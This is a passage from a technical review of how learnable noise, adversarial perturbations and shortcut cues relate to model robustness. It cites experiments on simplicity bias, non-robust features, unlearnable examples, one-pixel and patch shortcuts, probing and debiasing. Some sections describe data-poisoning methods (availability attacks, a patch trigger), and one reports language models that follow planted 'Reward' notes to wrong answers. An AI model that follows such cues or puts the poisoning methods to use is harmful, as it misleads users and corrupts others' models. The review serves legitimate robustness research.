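The results so far might suggest that each model has a fixed order of preference among features. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* predicts instead that the preferred feature changes as the training set grows. It treats a trained network as if it had chosen the rule that gives the shortest total description of the training labels:

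total bits = bits to describe the rule + *N* × bits left per label,

where *N* is the number of training examples. The first term is a fixed cost, and the second grows with the data. A simple but unreliable rule is therefore the cheaper choice for small datasets, and a complex but accurate rule is cheaper for large ones. The switch comes at

*N* = (extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits per label that it saves).

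In one experiment, networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digit's shape determined the label, while its color agreed with the label in 75% of the images. A rule based on color leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, and a perfect rule based on shape leaves none. If the shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the color rule (an invented figure), the switch from color to shape comes at about 2,500 images. If the color agreed with the label 90% of the time, the color rule would leave only 0.47 bits per label, and the switch would come at about 4,300 images.

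The same reasoning explains the role of evidence in the earlier experiments. Each shortcut-only example adds to the description length under the shortcut rule. A harder task feature takes more bits to describe, so it takes more of these examples before using that feature gives a shorter total description.

More data can also make a model less robust. In another experiment, the digit's shape indicated the correct label in only 85% of images. Two opposite conventions linked color to label, each in half of the images, so color alone did not predict the label. A column of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of 100 patterns, 50 for each convention. A network that memorized all the patterns could identify the convention and then read the label from the color without error. The networks relied on shape when trained on moderate amounts of data, but with large amounts they switched to combining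 pattern and color, a rule that fails when the patterns or conventions change.

To check which feature a network used, the experimenters tested it on held-out images in which only one feature still predicted the label. They also shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. They defined the observed switch as the training-set size at which the drop in accuracy for one feature overtook the drop for the other. To predict the switch, they estimated the cost of each rule from separate networks, trained on data in which they had shuffled every other feature. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switches were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976.

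This is a strong result for a quantitative theory, but its scope is narrow. The networks had two hidden layers and the images were small. The theory also assumes that each rule uses its own separate features, so it predicts sudden switches, whereas the real networks changed gradually. For text classifiers, the result implies that a cue a model relies on after training on 2,000 reviews may not matter after 200,000, even though the cue is just as easy to read.

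### When the cue points to no label

These experiments are good evidence that a model relies more on a cue that is easier to read, provided that the cue is tied to a label during training. They also support using learnability to predict which perturbations would become shortcuts if they happened to coincide with a label in real training data. These predictions should be fairly accurate because measuring learnability also ties the perturbation to a label.

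Jia and Wu (2026) found in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* that a cue's tie to a label is essential. They trained three language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "Reward: 5" always marked the correct option and "Reward: 0" marked the others. When they moved the higher reward to a wrong option in the test, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained on the same questions without notes. A nonsense word in place of "Reward" worked just as well. When the test questions had no notes, the models trained with notes still answered 72–78% correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

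In another experiment, Jia and Wu kept the note and the model the same and varied only how often the note marked the correct option in training. The model followed a misplaced note on 5% of questions when the training notes had been right half the time, and on 95% when they had always been right. The note was equally easy to read in both cases, so legibility does not explain the difference in reliance.

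Leet has no such association when the classifier is trained on clean reviews. The toy network with the sentiment score *w·h* shows why this matters. Suppose that leet shifts a review's representation *h* by *d*, which is perpendicular to the representations of all clean reviews. Each training step changes the weights *w* by adding or subtracting multiples of the training examples' representations.

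- If leet accompanies positive reviews in training, a step that adds a multiple *c* of such a review, *h + d*, to the weights raises *w·d* by *c*|*d*|². A shift twice as large makes the network's reliance on leet grow four times as fast early in training. Ease of reading has a direct effect.
- If all the training reviews are clean, no step changes *w·d* at all. It keeps whatever value it had at the start, however large or easy to detect the shift is.

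Real shifts will not be exactly perpendicular to clean text. Leet may move "delight" towards the representation of another word, and the score will change because the weights already respond to that direction. The damage then depends on how much the shift overlaps with what the network has learned about sentiment. A larger shift may well overlap more, so learnability and damage could still rise together, but the mechanism in the controlled experiments would not be the cause.

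The errors should also differ. A model that has learned a shortcut errs towards the label that accompanied the cue in training, and its accuracy rises when the cue still matches the correct label. A perturbation that is not associated with any label has no such predictable direction. It may push a given classifier towards one label by chance, but classifiers trained from different random starting points may be pushed towards different labels. The shortcuts in these experiments also leave the task feature intact, so a model that ignored the shortcut could still answer correctly, whereas leet damages the words that carry the sentiment.

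Pretraining could narrow the gap between the two situations. Leet may have coincided with certain topics or tones in the pretraining text, and the model may carry those associations into its new task. Jia and Wu found that a model trained on general instructions, without any notes, followed the misplaced note on 59.7% of questions, which suggests that a model can follow a cue that was absent from its later training. Training on plain multiple-choice questions may therefore suppress an existing tendency to follow such notes. However, a high reward next to an option is a fairly clear hint to any reader, whereas leet does not point to any answer.

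A feature that is easy to extract from a model's representations also does not necessarily influence the model's behavior. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied 25 retrievers, which are models that represent questions and documents as lists of numbers to match them. A person's gender was easier to extract from these representations than their occupation, and the retrievers performed unequally on questions about women and men. When the researchers removed the gender information from the representations, the inequality remained. They concluded that the inequality probably came from the questions or the documents.

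## Experiments with perturbations designed to be learned or to fool

With natural noise such as typing errors, researchers can only measure how learnable and how damaging it is. They can instead design a perturbation to have one of these properties and test whether it also has the other. If learnability is enough to make a perturbation damaging, patterns built to be easy to learn should harm models trained without them. If damage requires learnability, changes built to fool a model should contain a cue that a new model can learn. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and ships.

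### How a tiny change fools a network

An adversarial perturbation can be too small for people to notice because the algorithm that computes it coordinates thousands of tiny changes. Suppose a model scores an image with a weighted sum of its 3,072 values (three color values per pixel), and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. The algorithm may change each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 8/255, a common limit for changes that people do not see. If it raises the values with positive weights and lowers the others, the score changes by

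3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If an attack picks the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. An equally large perturbation whose changes all push the score the same way has 55 times the effect. For deep networks, the standard way to find such a perturbation is projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recalculates the most effective direction before each one.

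### What a new model learns from adversarial images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether perturbations that fool one model can teach another.

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and alter the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. A picture of a dog may now have the label "ship", although people still see a dog.
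4. Train a new model on these images and labels alone.
5. Test the new model on unaltered images with their correct labels.

One version used randomly chosen targets, while the other used a fixed target for each class, so "ship" might be the target for every dog image.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
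| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result with fixed targets is lower but more convincing. In that version, every training picture of a dog is labelled "ship", so a model that relied on the visible dog would call dogs ships in the test and score close to zero. The model scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something about real ships from the perturbations on pictures of dogs. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, because they help classify natural images but a small change can reverse them.

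The result with random targets may have another partial explanation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of features that small changes cannot reverse. He trained a linear classifier that could use only ten such features. Its accuracy on clean images was 23.5% after training on the random-target set, but only 6.8% after training on the fixed-target set. These traces therefore explain some of the random-target result and apparently none of the fixed-target result.

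So standard adversarial perturbations are damaging and carry a learnable cue. This fits the claim about learnability, but the experiment suggests that neither property causes the other. The patterns in these perturbations also occur in natural pictures of ships. The first model became sensitive to them because they helped it recognise ships, and the second could learn about ships from them for the same reason. Both the damage and the ease of learning would come from the clean training data. This explanation is harder to apply to leet, because clean reviews do not contain it.

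Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether changing the training data would change a model's vulnerability. They built one set of images that kept mainly the features used by a model trained to resist attacks, and another set from the features of an ordinary model. They then trained a new model on each set in the ordinary way. Both new models were accurate on clean images, but the first was also fairly resistant to attack, while the second had almost no resistance. The features in the training data therefore affect how vulnerable a model becomes, even when the training method stays the same.

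They also computed adversarial images for one network, a ResNet-50, and measured how often these fooled networks of five designs. The designs that had learned most from the fixed-target images were also fooled most often. The claim predicts this pattern across models, and the ease of learning was measured in a separate training run, as it should be. However, five designs are very few, and a design similar to ResNet-50 would probably both learn more from its adversarial images and be fooled by them more often.

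### Perturbations that fool one network and teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied with perturbations that do not teach a new model about the target class. He trained one network to attack and ten more of the same design (ResNet-18) from different random starting points. He then searched for a small change to each image that minimised

loss of the attacked network on the target class + average loss of the ten others on the true class.

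The first term is small when the attacked network outputs the target class, and the second is small when the other networks still classify the image correctly. Minimising the sum therefore favours perturbations that exploit quirks of one network over those that add real features of the target class. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment, using the next class in the list as each image's target.

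| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New model trained on the altered images: share of clean images given their true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Same model: share of clean images given the next class in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The model trained on Nakkiran's images learned from their visible content and so gave most clean images the shifted label, as one would expect if the images had not been perturbed.

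Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their trend across network designs, since new networks learn little from them and are rarely fooled by them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still draws this distinction, using the term "adversarial bugs" for samples that do not directly use non-robust features.

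Nakkiran's perturbations do not prove that a perturbation can do great damage without being learnable. One reason is that both the picture and the perturbation predicted the label during training, and the model relied on the picture. Learnability is measured with random labels, so that only the perturbation predicts the label. A network might well learn to detect Nakkiran's perturbations under those conditions, but he did not test this.

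The other difficulty is that nearly all of the damage disappears when the same architecture is trained again from a different initialization. Zhang, Pan and colleagues measure learnability and robustness on separately trained networks, so their claim can only apply to weaknesses that such networks share. Typing errors are not tailored to any network, so weaknesses specific to one network probably contribute little to the damage they do.

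Nakkiran also gave an example of fragility caused by training. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the images. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier could tolerate changes of 0.9 in every pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted 99.9% of the labels of 10,000 training images, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the same data, and fitting the wrong labels made it fragile.

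### Data built to be learned too easily

Other researchers have designed patterns that a model finds easier to learn than the content of a picture, usually to protect personal photographs from companies that might train on them without permission. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) added faint noise to training images and adjusted the noise to make a model's training loss as small as possible. When a model can predict the label from the noise, training does little to make it learn anything else. The name "unlearnable" refers to the pictures and not to the noise, which is highly learnable. With one noise pattern per class, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 94.95% to 16.42%.

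Even unoptimised noise disrupts training if it is tied to the label. When Huang and colleagues added the same random pattern to every image in a class, the network first learned useful content but lost it after about 15 passes through the data. When they gave each image its own random pattern, the network learned normally. The noise was equally strong in both cases, so the harm came from the link between pattern and label.

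Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, investigated why such patterns are so effective. They trained a linear classifier on perturbations from several published methods to predict each picture's class from the perturbation alone. It fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the training labels, compared with 49.9% when trained on the clean pictures. The perturbations were therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that weighted sums of their pixel values can sort nearly all of them by class.

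To test whether this property was sufficient, they made separable patterns without pictures or networks. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around it, and spread each coordinate of a point over a block of 8 × 8 pixels. These patterns reduced the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.69% to 13.54%. Without the blocks, accuracy stayed high because the training procedure randomly cropped and flipped the images. Separability alone is therefore not sufficient, and how easily a pattern is learned depends partly on how the model is trained. In *SoK*, a review of 187 works on keeping knowledge out of models, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) likewise note that such protections often fail under common training techniques.

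An even simpler model, a linear classifier, is enough to compute perturbations that work on ordinary image networks. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, computed theirs this way in less than a minute on one graphics processor and lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. Like Yu and colleagues, they found little effect when part of the training set was clean. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on 20% clean and 80% perturbed images reached 86.3% accuracy, and one trained on the clean 20% alone reached 86.5%, so the perturbed images added nothing useful but did not stop the network from learning from the clean ones.

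The smallest pattern of this kind is a single pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried all 1,024 positions with eight extreme colors to find, for each class, the combination that would change its images most and most consistently. They then set that pixel to that color in every training image of the class. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images scored 15.56% on clean test images, compared with 94.01% for one trained on clean images. Every network they tried fitted the altered images within a few passes through the data, much faster than it fitted clean ones.

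Clean accuracy depended heavily on how consistent the mark was. It was 46.22% when the position was fixed for each class but the color was random, and 85.34% when the color was fixed but the position varied. All three versions change one pixel, yet they differ widely in how strongly they draw the network away from the picture. This separates size from ease of learning, which tend to go together in natural noise.

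### The same patterns on models trained without them

The claim about vulnerability, however, concerns perturbations that first appear at test time. Wu and colleagues tested this case too. They trained networks on clean images, noisy images or images with one altered pixel, then tested each network on all three kinds.

| Test images | Trained on clean images | Trained with error-minimising noise | Trained with one-pixel marks |
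|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.96% | 25.16% | 15.48% |
| With error-minimising noise | 94.00% | 99.99% | 15.54% |
| With one-pixel marks | 99.52% | 25.07% | 99.97% |

As the first column shows, the one-pixel marks lowered the clean-trained network's accuracy by 0.4 points, and the noise lowered it by 6.0 points. To find out which pattern networks rely on more, Wu and colleagues put the patterns on other, randomly chosen images. The network trained with one-pixel marks gave the answer that matched the mark 72% of the time, while the network trained with noise gave the answer that matched the noise 49% of the time. The pixel was the stronger cue but did less damage to the clean-trained network, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts, though two patterns are too few to establish a trend.

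These figures come from the clean-trained network's training images, which is why its accuracy is close to 100%. New images lie closer to the boundary between classes on average, so the marks might change the predicted class of more of them. A 2026 experiment avoids this problem.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and saved a copy. They then continued training with a slightly brighter patch of 4 × 4 pixels in the lower right corner of every automobile image, leaving all labels correct. They compared each network's predictions on 9,000 test images of other classes with and without the patch. Adding the patch changed 33.5% of predictions by the network trained with it, but only 1.2% of those by the clean-trained copy, on average over five runs.

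Because the patch changes 1.2% of the model's predictions, it can lower accuracy on these images by at most 1.2 points, and by less if some predictions change from one wrong label to another. A model can therefore be almost unaffected by a mark and still come to depend on it once the mark predicts a label. Similarly, Wu and colleagues observed that a network trained on clean images came to rely on the pixel after further training on one-pixel images.

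The size of the contrast should be interpreted with some caution. The clean-trained copy had less training in total, so the two networks differ in more than their exposure to the patch. A better control would have continued training on clean automobiles for just as long. The experimenters also required the patch to be strong enough to raise sensitivity by at least 30 percentage points in preliminary runs. Weak, medium and strong patches raised it by 12.7, 32.7 and 41.8 points, and they used the medium one. The 33.5% therefore partly reflects that choice, but the 1.2% is not evidence of hidden fragility.

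Further training also suggests that the network is sensitive to the patch because it associates the patch with the label. Zhang, Ren and colleagues briefly trained the patch-trained network again with data that included 50 new examples, about half of which showed other objects with the patch and were correctly labeled. Sensitivity fell from 33.5% to about 10%. Training with the same pictures without the patch lowered it by only 8.7 points.

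### The four combinations

The experiments can be arranged by whether a perturbation is easy to learn and whether it harms a model trained without it.

| | Harms a clean-trained model | Hardly affects a clean-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | Standard adversarial perturbations | One-pixel marks; the 4 × 4 patch |
| Hard to learn | Nakkiran's perturbations, on the network he attacked | Nakkiran's perturbations, on newly trained networks |

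The top row is well supported, although none of these experiments measured average learnability. Every image in the unlearnable datasets has its mark, which corresponds to *p* = 1, where even mild perturbations are learnable. But networks learned the one-pixel marks even though they could have learned from the pictures instead, and they learned the marks faster than they learned clean images. Such marks are therefore unlikely to be hard to learn from a small number of examples.

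The bottom row of the table is provisional. Networks learned from the picture instead of Nakkiran's perturbations, but this does not show that the perturbations are hard to detect. Their place in the table also depends on whether "model" means one trained network or a design that anyone can train again. If it means a design, they belong only in the right-hand cell, and the left-hand cell is empty. Faint random noise may not be a better example of a perturbation that is hard to learn and harmless. Networks generally tolerate it, but even noise that differs from image to image may have a recognisable texture, so a network might easily learn to tell noisy images from clean ones.

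The upper right cell refutes the claim that every easily learned perturbation harms a clean-trained model, and makes it hard to maintain that learnability causes damage on its own. Someone who thinks learnability plays a causal role would have to add a condition, for example that the perturbation must also disturb the features the model uses for its task, as it must in the toy network described earlier.

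Designed patterns are much weaker evidence against a tendency among natural perturbations. Wu and colleagues searched 8,192 combinations per class for the most conspicuous one-pixel change. Nobody selects typing errors or leet in this way, and a natural perturbation that leaves a strong mark usually also alters much of the text. Exceptions found by such a search do not disprove a tendency, and the correlation on IMDB already allows for many exceptions.

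The exceptions hint that the tendency comes from a confounder in natural noise, the size of the change. When designers keep the mark conspicuous but leave the rest of the picture intact, it does almost no damage. This evidence comes from image networks, however, and a text classifier might react more strongly to a single strange token than an image network does to a single strange pixel.

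## Experiments that change a model or its internal states

Experimenters can also change the model instead of the perturbation. If a perturbation does damage because a model detects it easily, making it harder for the model to detect should reduce the damage. Conversely, experimenters can make a model depend less on a feature and check whether the feature becomes harder to detect. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, but mostly on grammatical properties and shortcuts, so the results may not apply to typing errors or leet.

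### A model can encode a feature without using it

Most of these experiments measure extractability, or how easily a probe can read a feature from a model's internal representation. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a successful probe shows that the representation contains the feature but not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which all the training texts had the same value of some linguistic property (say, all in the past tense), so the model gained nothing by representing it. Probes could still learn to read the property. In the toy network with the sentiment score *w·h*, any number in *h* whose weight is zero has no effect on the score, but a probe could still read it.

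Finding out whether a model uses a feature requires intervening on the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this by erasing grammatical properties from BERT's last layer.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's representation of the word.
2. Remove from the representation the directions that the probe relied on.
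3. Repeat with new probes until none does better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Let BERT output a word from what is left, and compare its accuracy with that before the removal.

Removing anything from a representation may do harm, so they also removed equal numbers of random directions as a control.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed | BERT's word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
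|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by about 4. Restoring the correct tags and retraining the output layer raised accuracy to 97.3%, so the missing tags can account for the drop. Phrase boundaries were also easy to read from BERT's internal states, but erasing them did not reduce accuracy.

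Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to BERT was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general (the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.84), but the phrase-boundary results are enough to show that a probe can detect a feature that the model does not use. The feature may go unused only at one layer or in one setting. BERT could have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and when Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than the random control did.

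### Training against a cue can make it easier to read

BERT made its mistake about the lawyer and the judge because it relied on word overlap, the cue that every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Several training methods reduce this reliance. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) asked whether these methods also make the cue less extractable.

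The methods first train a deliberately weak model, which tends to pick up only the cue. The main model then pays less attention to examples that the weak model gets right. In one method, debiased focal loss, each training example has the weight

(1 − *p*)^γ,

where *p* is the weak model's probability for the correct label and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 1, an example with *p* = 0.5 counts five times as much as one with *p* = 0.9. With γ = 4 it counts 625 times as much.

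Mendelson and Belinkov measured extractability as compression, the number of bits needed to send the probe's labels without a model, divided by the description length. Higher compression means that the cue is easier to read. For word overlap in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, compression was 1.9 in BERT before any training on the task, 3.2 after ordinary training, and 4.8 in one model trained with debiased focal loss. That last model relied much less on the cue than the ordinary one. On pairs where overlap wrongly suggests that the second sentence follows from the first, it was 75.3% accurate, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training. All eight debiased models had higher compression and higher accuracy on these pairs than the ordinary one.

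The pattern was less uniform elsewhere. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated extractability with the gain in accuracy for seven combinations of cue and dataset. Six correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the one for negation words in MNLI was −0.26. Each involves only six to eight models, so none is clearly different from zero on its own. On SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, two methods reduced models' reliance on word overlap while compression fell slightly.

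The test of γ is more convincing because it varies one setting within one method. As γ rose from 1 to 4, word overlap became easier to extract. Nine general linguistic properties were about as easy to extract from the debiased models as from ordinarily trained ones, so debiasing did not simply enrich the models' representations in general.

In most of these models, reliance on the cue fell while its extractability rose, so the fall in reliance cannot have come from making the cue harder to extract. If perturbations behaved the same way, a model could become less fragile without the perturbations becoming harder to learn. But word overlap differs from a typing error in an important respect.

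### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Word overlap is evidence about whether one sentence follows from another, even though it does not settle the matter. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that this explains why debiased models still represent it. They define two probabilities for a feature and a label:

- The *probability of necessity* applies to texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that changing the feature would change the correct label.
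- The *probability of sufficiency* applies to texts that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to the sentiment. The word "not" often scores high on necessity, because removing it can reverse the meaning, but low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the other words. A model that handles negation correctly has to represent "not". Training a model to drop the rule that "not" means negative sentiment may therefore leave the word just as easy to read from the model's representations, or make it easier.

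Joshi and colleagues tested this idea on sequences of ten numbers, similar to those of Lovering and colleagues. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two numbers matched, and the presence of a 2 was irrelevant. In the other, the label was 1 if either the first two numbers matched or the sequence contained a 2, but not both. The 2 was necessary in this second task because removing it always flipped the label. They varied how strongly the 2 coincided with one label in training, trained a recurrent network on each version, and measured how easily a probe could detect the presence of a 2.

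When the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to read as its association with the label weakened. It stayed easy to read when it was necessary, even when it appeared equally often with both labels.

They found a similar contrast in English. They added "!!" to a quarter of the sentence pairs from MNLI, and 90% of the marked pairs had the label "neutral". The table shows compression for this mark and for word overlap in RoBERTa-large after ordinary training and after three kinds of correction. One of these corrections, subsampling, drops training examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. The other two use a weak model.

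| Training | "!!" (irrelevant) | Word overlap (necessary) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.6 | 3.5 |
| Subsampling | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 | 3.9 |

Subsampling made the irrelevant cue "!!" much harder to extract, although a probe could still detect it with 97.7% accuracy. Debiased focal loss did not, so this cue reliably becomes harder to extract only when training removes its association with the label. None of the methods made word overlap harder to extract.

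These experiments also show that extractability can be a result of training. When the experimenters changed the association between cue and label, the extractability of the irrelevant cue changed too. If a probe can easily extract a cue from a model that relies on it, the reliance may have come first. Learnability partly avoids this problem because experimenters measure it in a separate training run that starts from the pretrained model rather than the finished classifier.

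By definition, a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, so the mark it leaves is more like "!!" than like word overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov's result is therefore a weaker objection to the claim about learnability than it first appears. The experiments with "!!" are also a textual counterpart to those with conspicuous but harmless marks in images. RoBERTa-large, trained only on examples ending in "!!", did about as well on examples without it. This reverses the usual robustness test, because the mark was removed instead of added. The result suggests that a model can be insensitive to a mark that it could easily learn to use.

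Leet is a harder case, because its digits are irrelevant but they replace letters in words that the classifier needs. In the toy network, one can split the shift that leet causes into a mark *m*, which is the same for all leet reviews, and a loss of sentiment information *s*, which differs between reviews:

change in score = *w·m* − *w·s*.

Suppose that *w* = (1, 0.5) and a clean review has *h* = (2, 0), for a score of 2. Leet adds the mark *m* = (0, −2) and removes *s* = (1.5, 0), so the score falls to −0.5 and the label flips. Erasing the second number, as Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech, would remove the mark and raise the score to 0.5. The label would be right again, but the score would still be only a quarter of the original. Experiments would have to measure how much of leet's real damage comes from the mark. Joshi and colleagues came closest to doing this when they erased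 features from RoBERTa-large. Erasing "!!" had little effect on task accuracy, while erasing word overlap lowered it sharply. They did not test whether erasing a mark protects a model that was not trained on it.

### Pulling clean and perturbed texts together

*Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* proposes using contrastive learning to lower a perturbation's learnability. Contrastive learning trains a model to give related texts similar representations and unrelated texts different ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if the related texts are a clean review and its perturbed copy, the perturbation should become harder for the model to identify, and the model may become more robust to it. They did not test this.

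Others have trained models in this way to make them more robust. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) adds a contrastive loss to a search model, which pulls each question towards its misspelled versions and away from other questions. *Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Learning Robust Textual Representations* (2021) aligns the representations of original and slightly altered texts, and *CDAE* (2026) also trains for stable representations. We found no study that measured both learnability and robustness before and after such training, so the proposal remains untested.

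There are reasons to doubt that contrastive training would lower learnability by much. A typical contrastive loss for a text is

−log [ e^(*s*/τ) / (e^(*s*/τ) + Σ e^(*sⱼ*/τ)) ],

where *s* is the similarity between the text and its perturbed copy, the *sⱼ* are its similarities to other texts, and τ is a small constant. Suppose that τ is 0.05 and there are 100 other texts, each with a similarity of 0.3. If the perturbed copy is no more similar than they are, the loss is 4.6. At a similarity of 0.9 it is already down to 0.0006, so the model gains almost nothing by moving the two any closer. With the usual measure of similarity, the cosine, 0.9 still leaves an angle of 26 degrees between them. If leet turns every review in roughly the same direction, a probe could detect an angle of that size easily.

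Consistency training, a related approach, puts even less pressure on the representation. The loss in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) has the form

(1 − β) × (loss on the search task) + β × (mismatch between the scores for clean and misspelled queries).

The second term is zero whenever the scores match, even if the model still represents the misspelling somewhere. The model could therefore ignore a perturbation and still be able to detect it.

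Measuring learnability also involves training the whole network, including the early layers, which still receive different tokens for leet and ordinary spelling. A network whose last layer hardly distinguishes the two might quickly relearn the difference. Contrastive training could therefore improve robustness but leave learnability almost unchanged.

If both did change as predicted, exposure could still be the explanation, because the model meets the perturbation during contrastive training. A fair comparison needs a second model that trains on the same perturbed texts without the contrastive loss. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders* compares data augmentation, the contrastive loss and a combination of the two, so adding a measurement of learnability to a design like this would go a long way. (Whether it would count as a valid intervention on learnability depends on conditions that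 causal theory supplies.)

### Noise inside language models

Two 2026 studies of how noise travels through language models measured representation shift, which is how far a perturbation moves a model's internal states. This is related to learnability, since a model cannot detect a change that leaves its internal states unchanged, but it is a different measure. A small shift may be easier to learn than a large one if the small shift always goes in the same direction and the large one varies in direction from text to text. Representation shift is also measured on the model as it is, so it does not show how the model responds to further training, as learnability does.

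Labiosa and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with Phi-3.5, whose internal states shifted less under typing errors but which lost more of its correct answers. They also used activation patching to investigate which layers are responsible for the failures within each model. They ran a model on a noisy maths problem, replaced the internal state at one layer with the state from the clean version of the problem, and checked whether the model now got the answer right.

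In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, restoring the clean state tended to help less in the layers that noise had shifted more, with correlations across layers of −0.88 and −0.72 respectively. Of the five models in the main comparison, only these two met the standard for trusting the patching results, which was that restoring every layer at once recovered at least 80% of the failures. In Gemma-2-9B, which did not meet that standard, the correlation was +0.39.

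Both correlations are uncertain because the effective sample size is only three to five. Labiosa and colleagues resampled blocks of layers and got intervals that exclude zero for both models. The simpler formula for independent points, applied to a sample of five, gives intervals that include zero, about −0.99 to +0.01 and −0.98 to +0.44. In Llama-3-8B, the shift grows with depth while patching helps most at the first layer, and any two quantities with opposite trends over depth will be negatively correlated. The correlation for Phi-3.5 is harder to interpret because Labiosa and colleagues also describe that model's shift as large in the early layers, where patching worked best. The result is good reason not to treat a large shift as a sign of a harmful one, but it does not establish that larger shifts tend to be less harmful.

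They then tried to repair the damage with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on noisy problems with the correct answers. In the three models with usable results, adapters in early and middle layers lowered accuracy on noisy problems by as much as 7.8 points, while adapters in the deepest layers raised it by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The early adapters also altered how all the later layers processed clean text. Changing a model's internal states to lower learnability may well have the same side effect.

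Like the contrastive proposal, one version of the repair rewarded stable representations, in this case by penalizing the adapted model when its states moved away from those of the original model. In Phi-3.5, the penalty reduced accuracy on noisy problems by 1.2 to 3.9 points. An earlier evaluation had found a gain of 7.3 points with the same approach, but it had cut answers off after 100 tokens and scored the unfinished ones as empty. With a 512-token limit, the same adapter reduced accuracy by 3.5 points. Labiosa and colleagues did not measure learnability, so the failure does not show what effect lowering learnability would have.

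The severity ranking of perturbations can depend on how one measures the damage. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of noise to encyclopedia text and gave it to GPT-2 and other language models. They measured the damage by output divergence, which is the share of the generated text that changes, and by negative log-likelihood, which is the model's average surprisal per token. The results below are for GPT-2 with 30% noise.

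| Perturbation | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood (3.92 on clean text) |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

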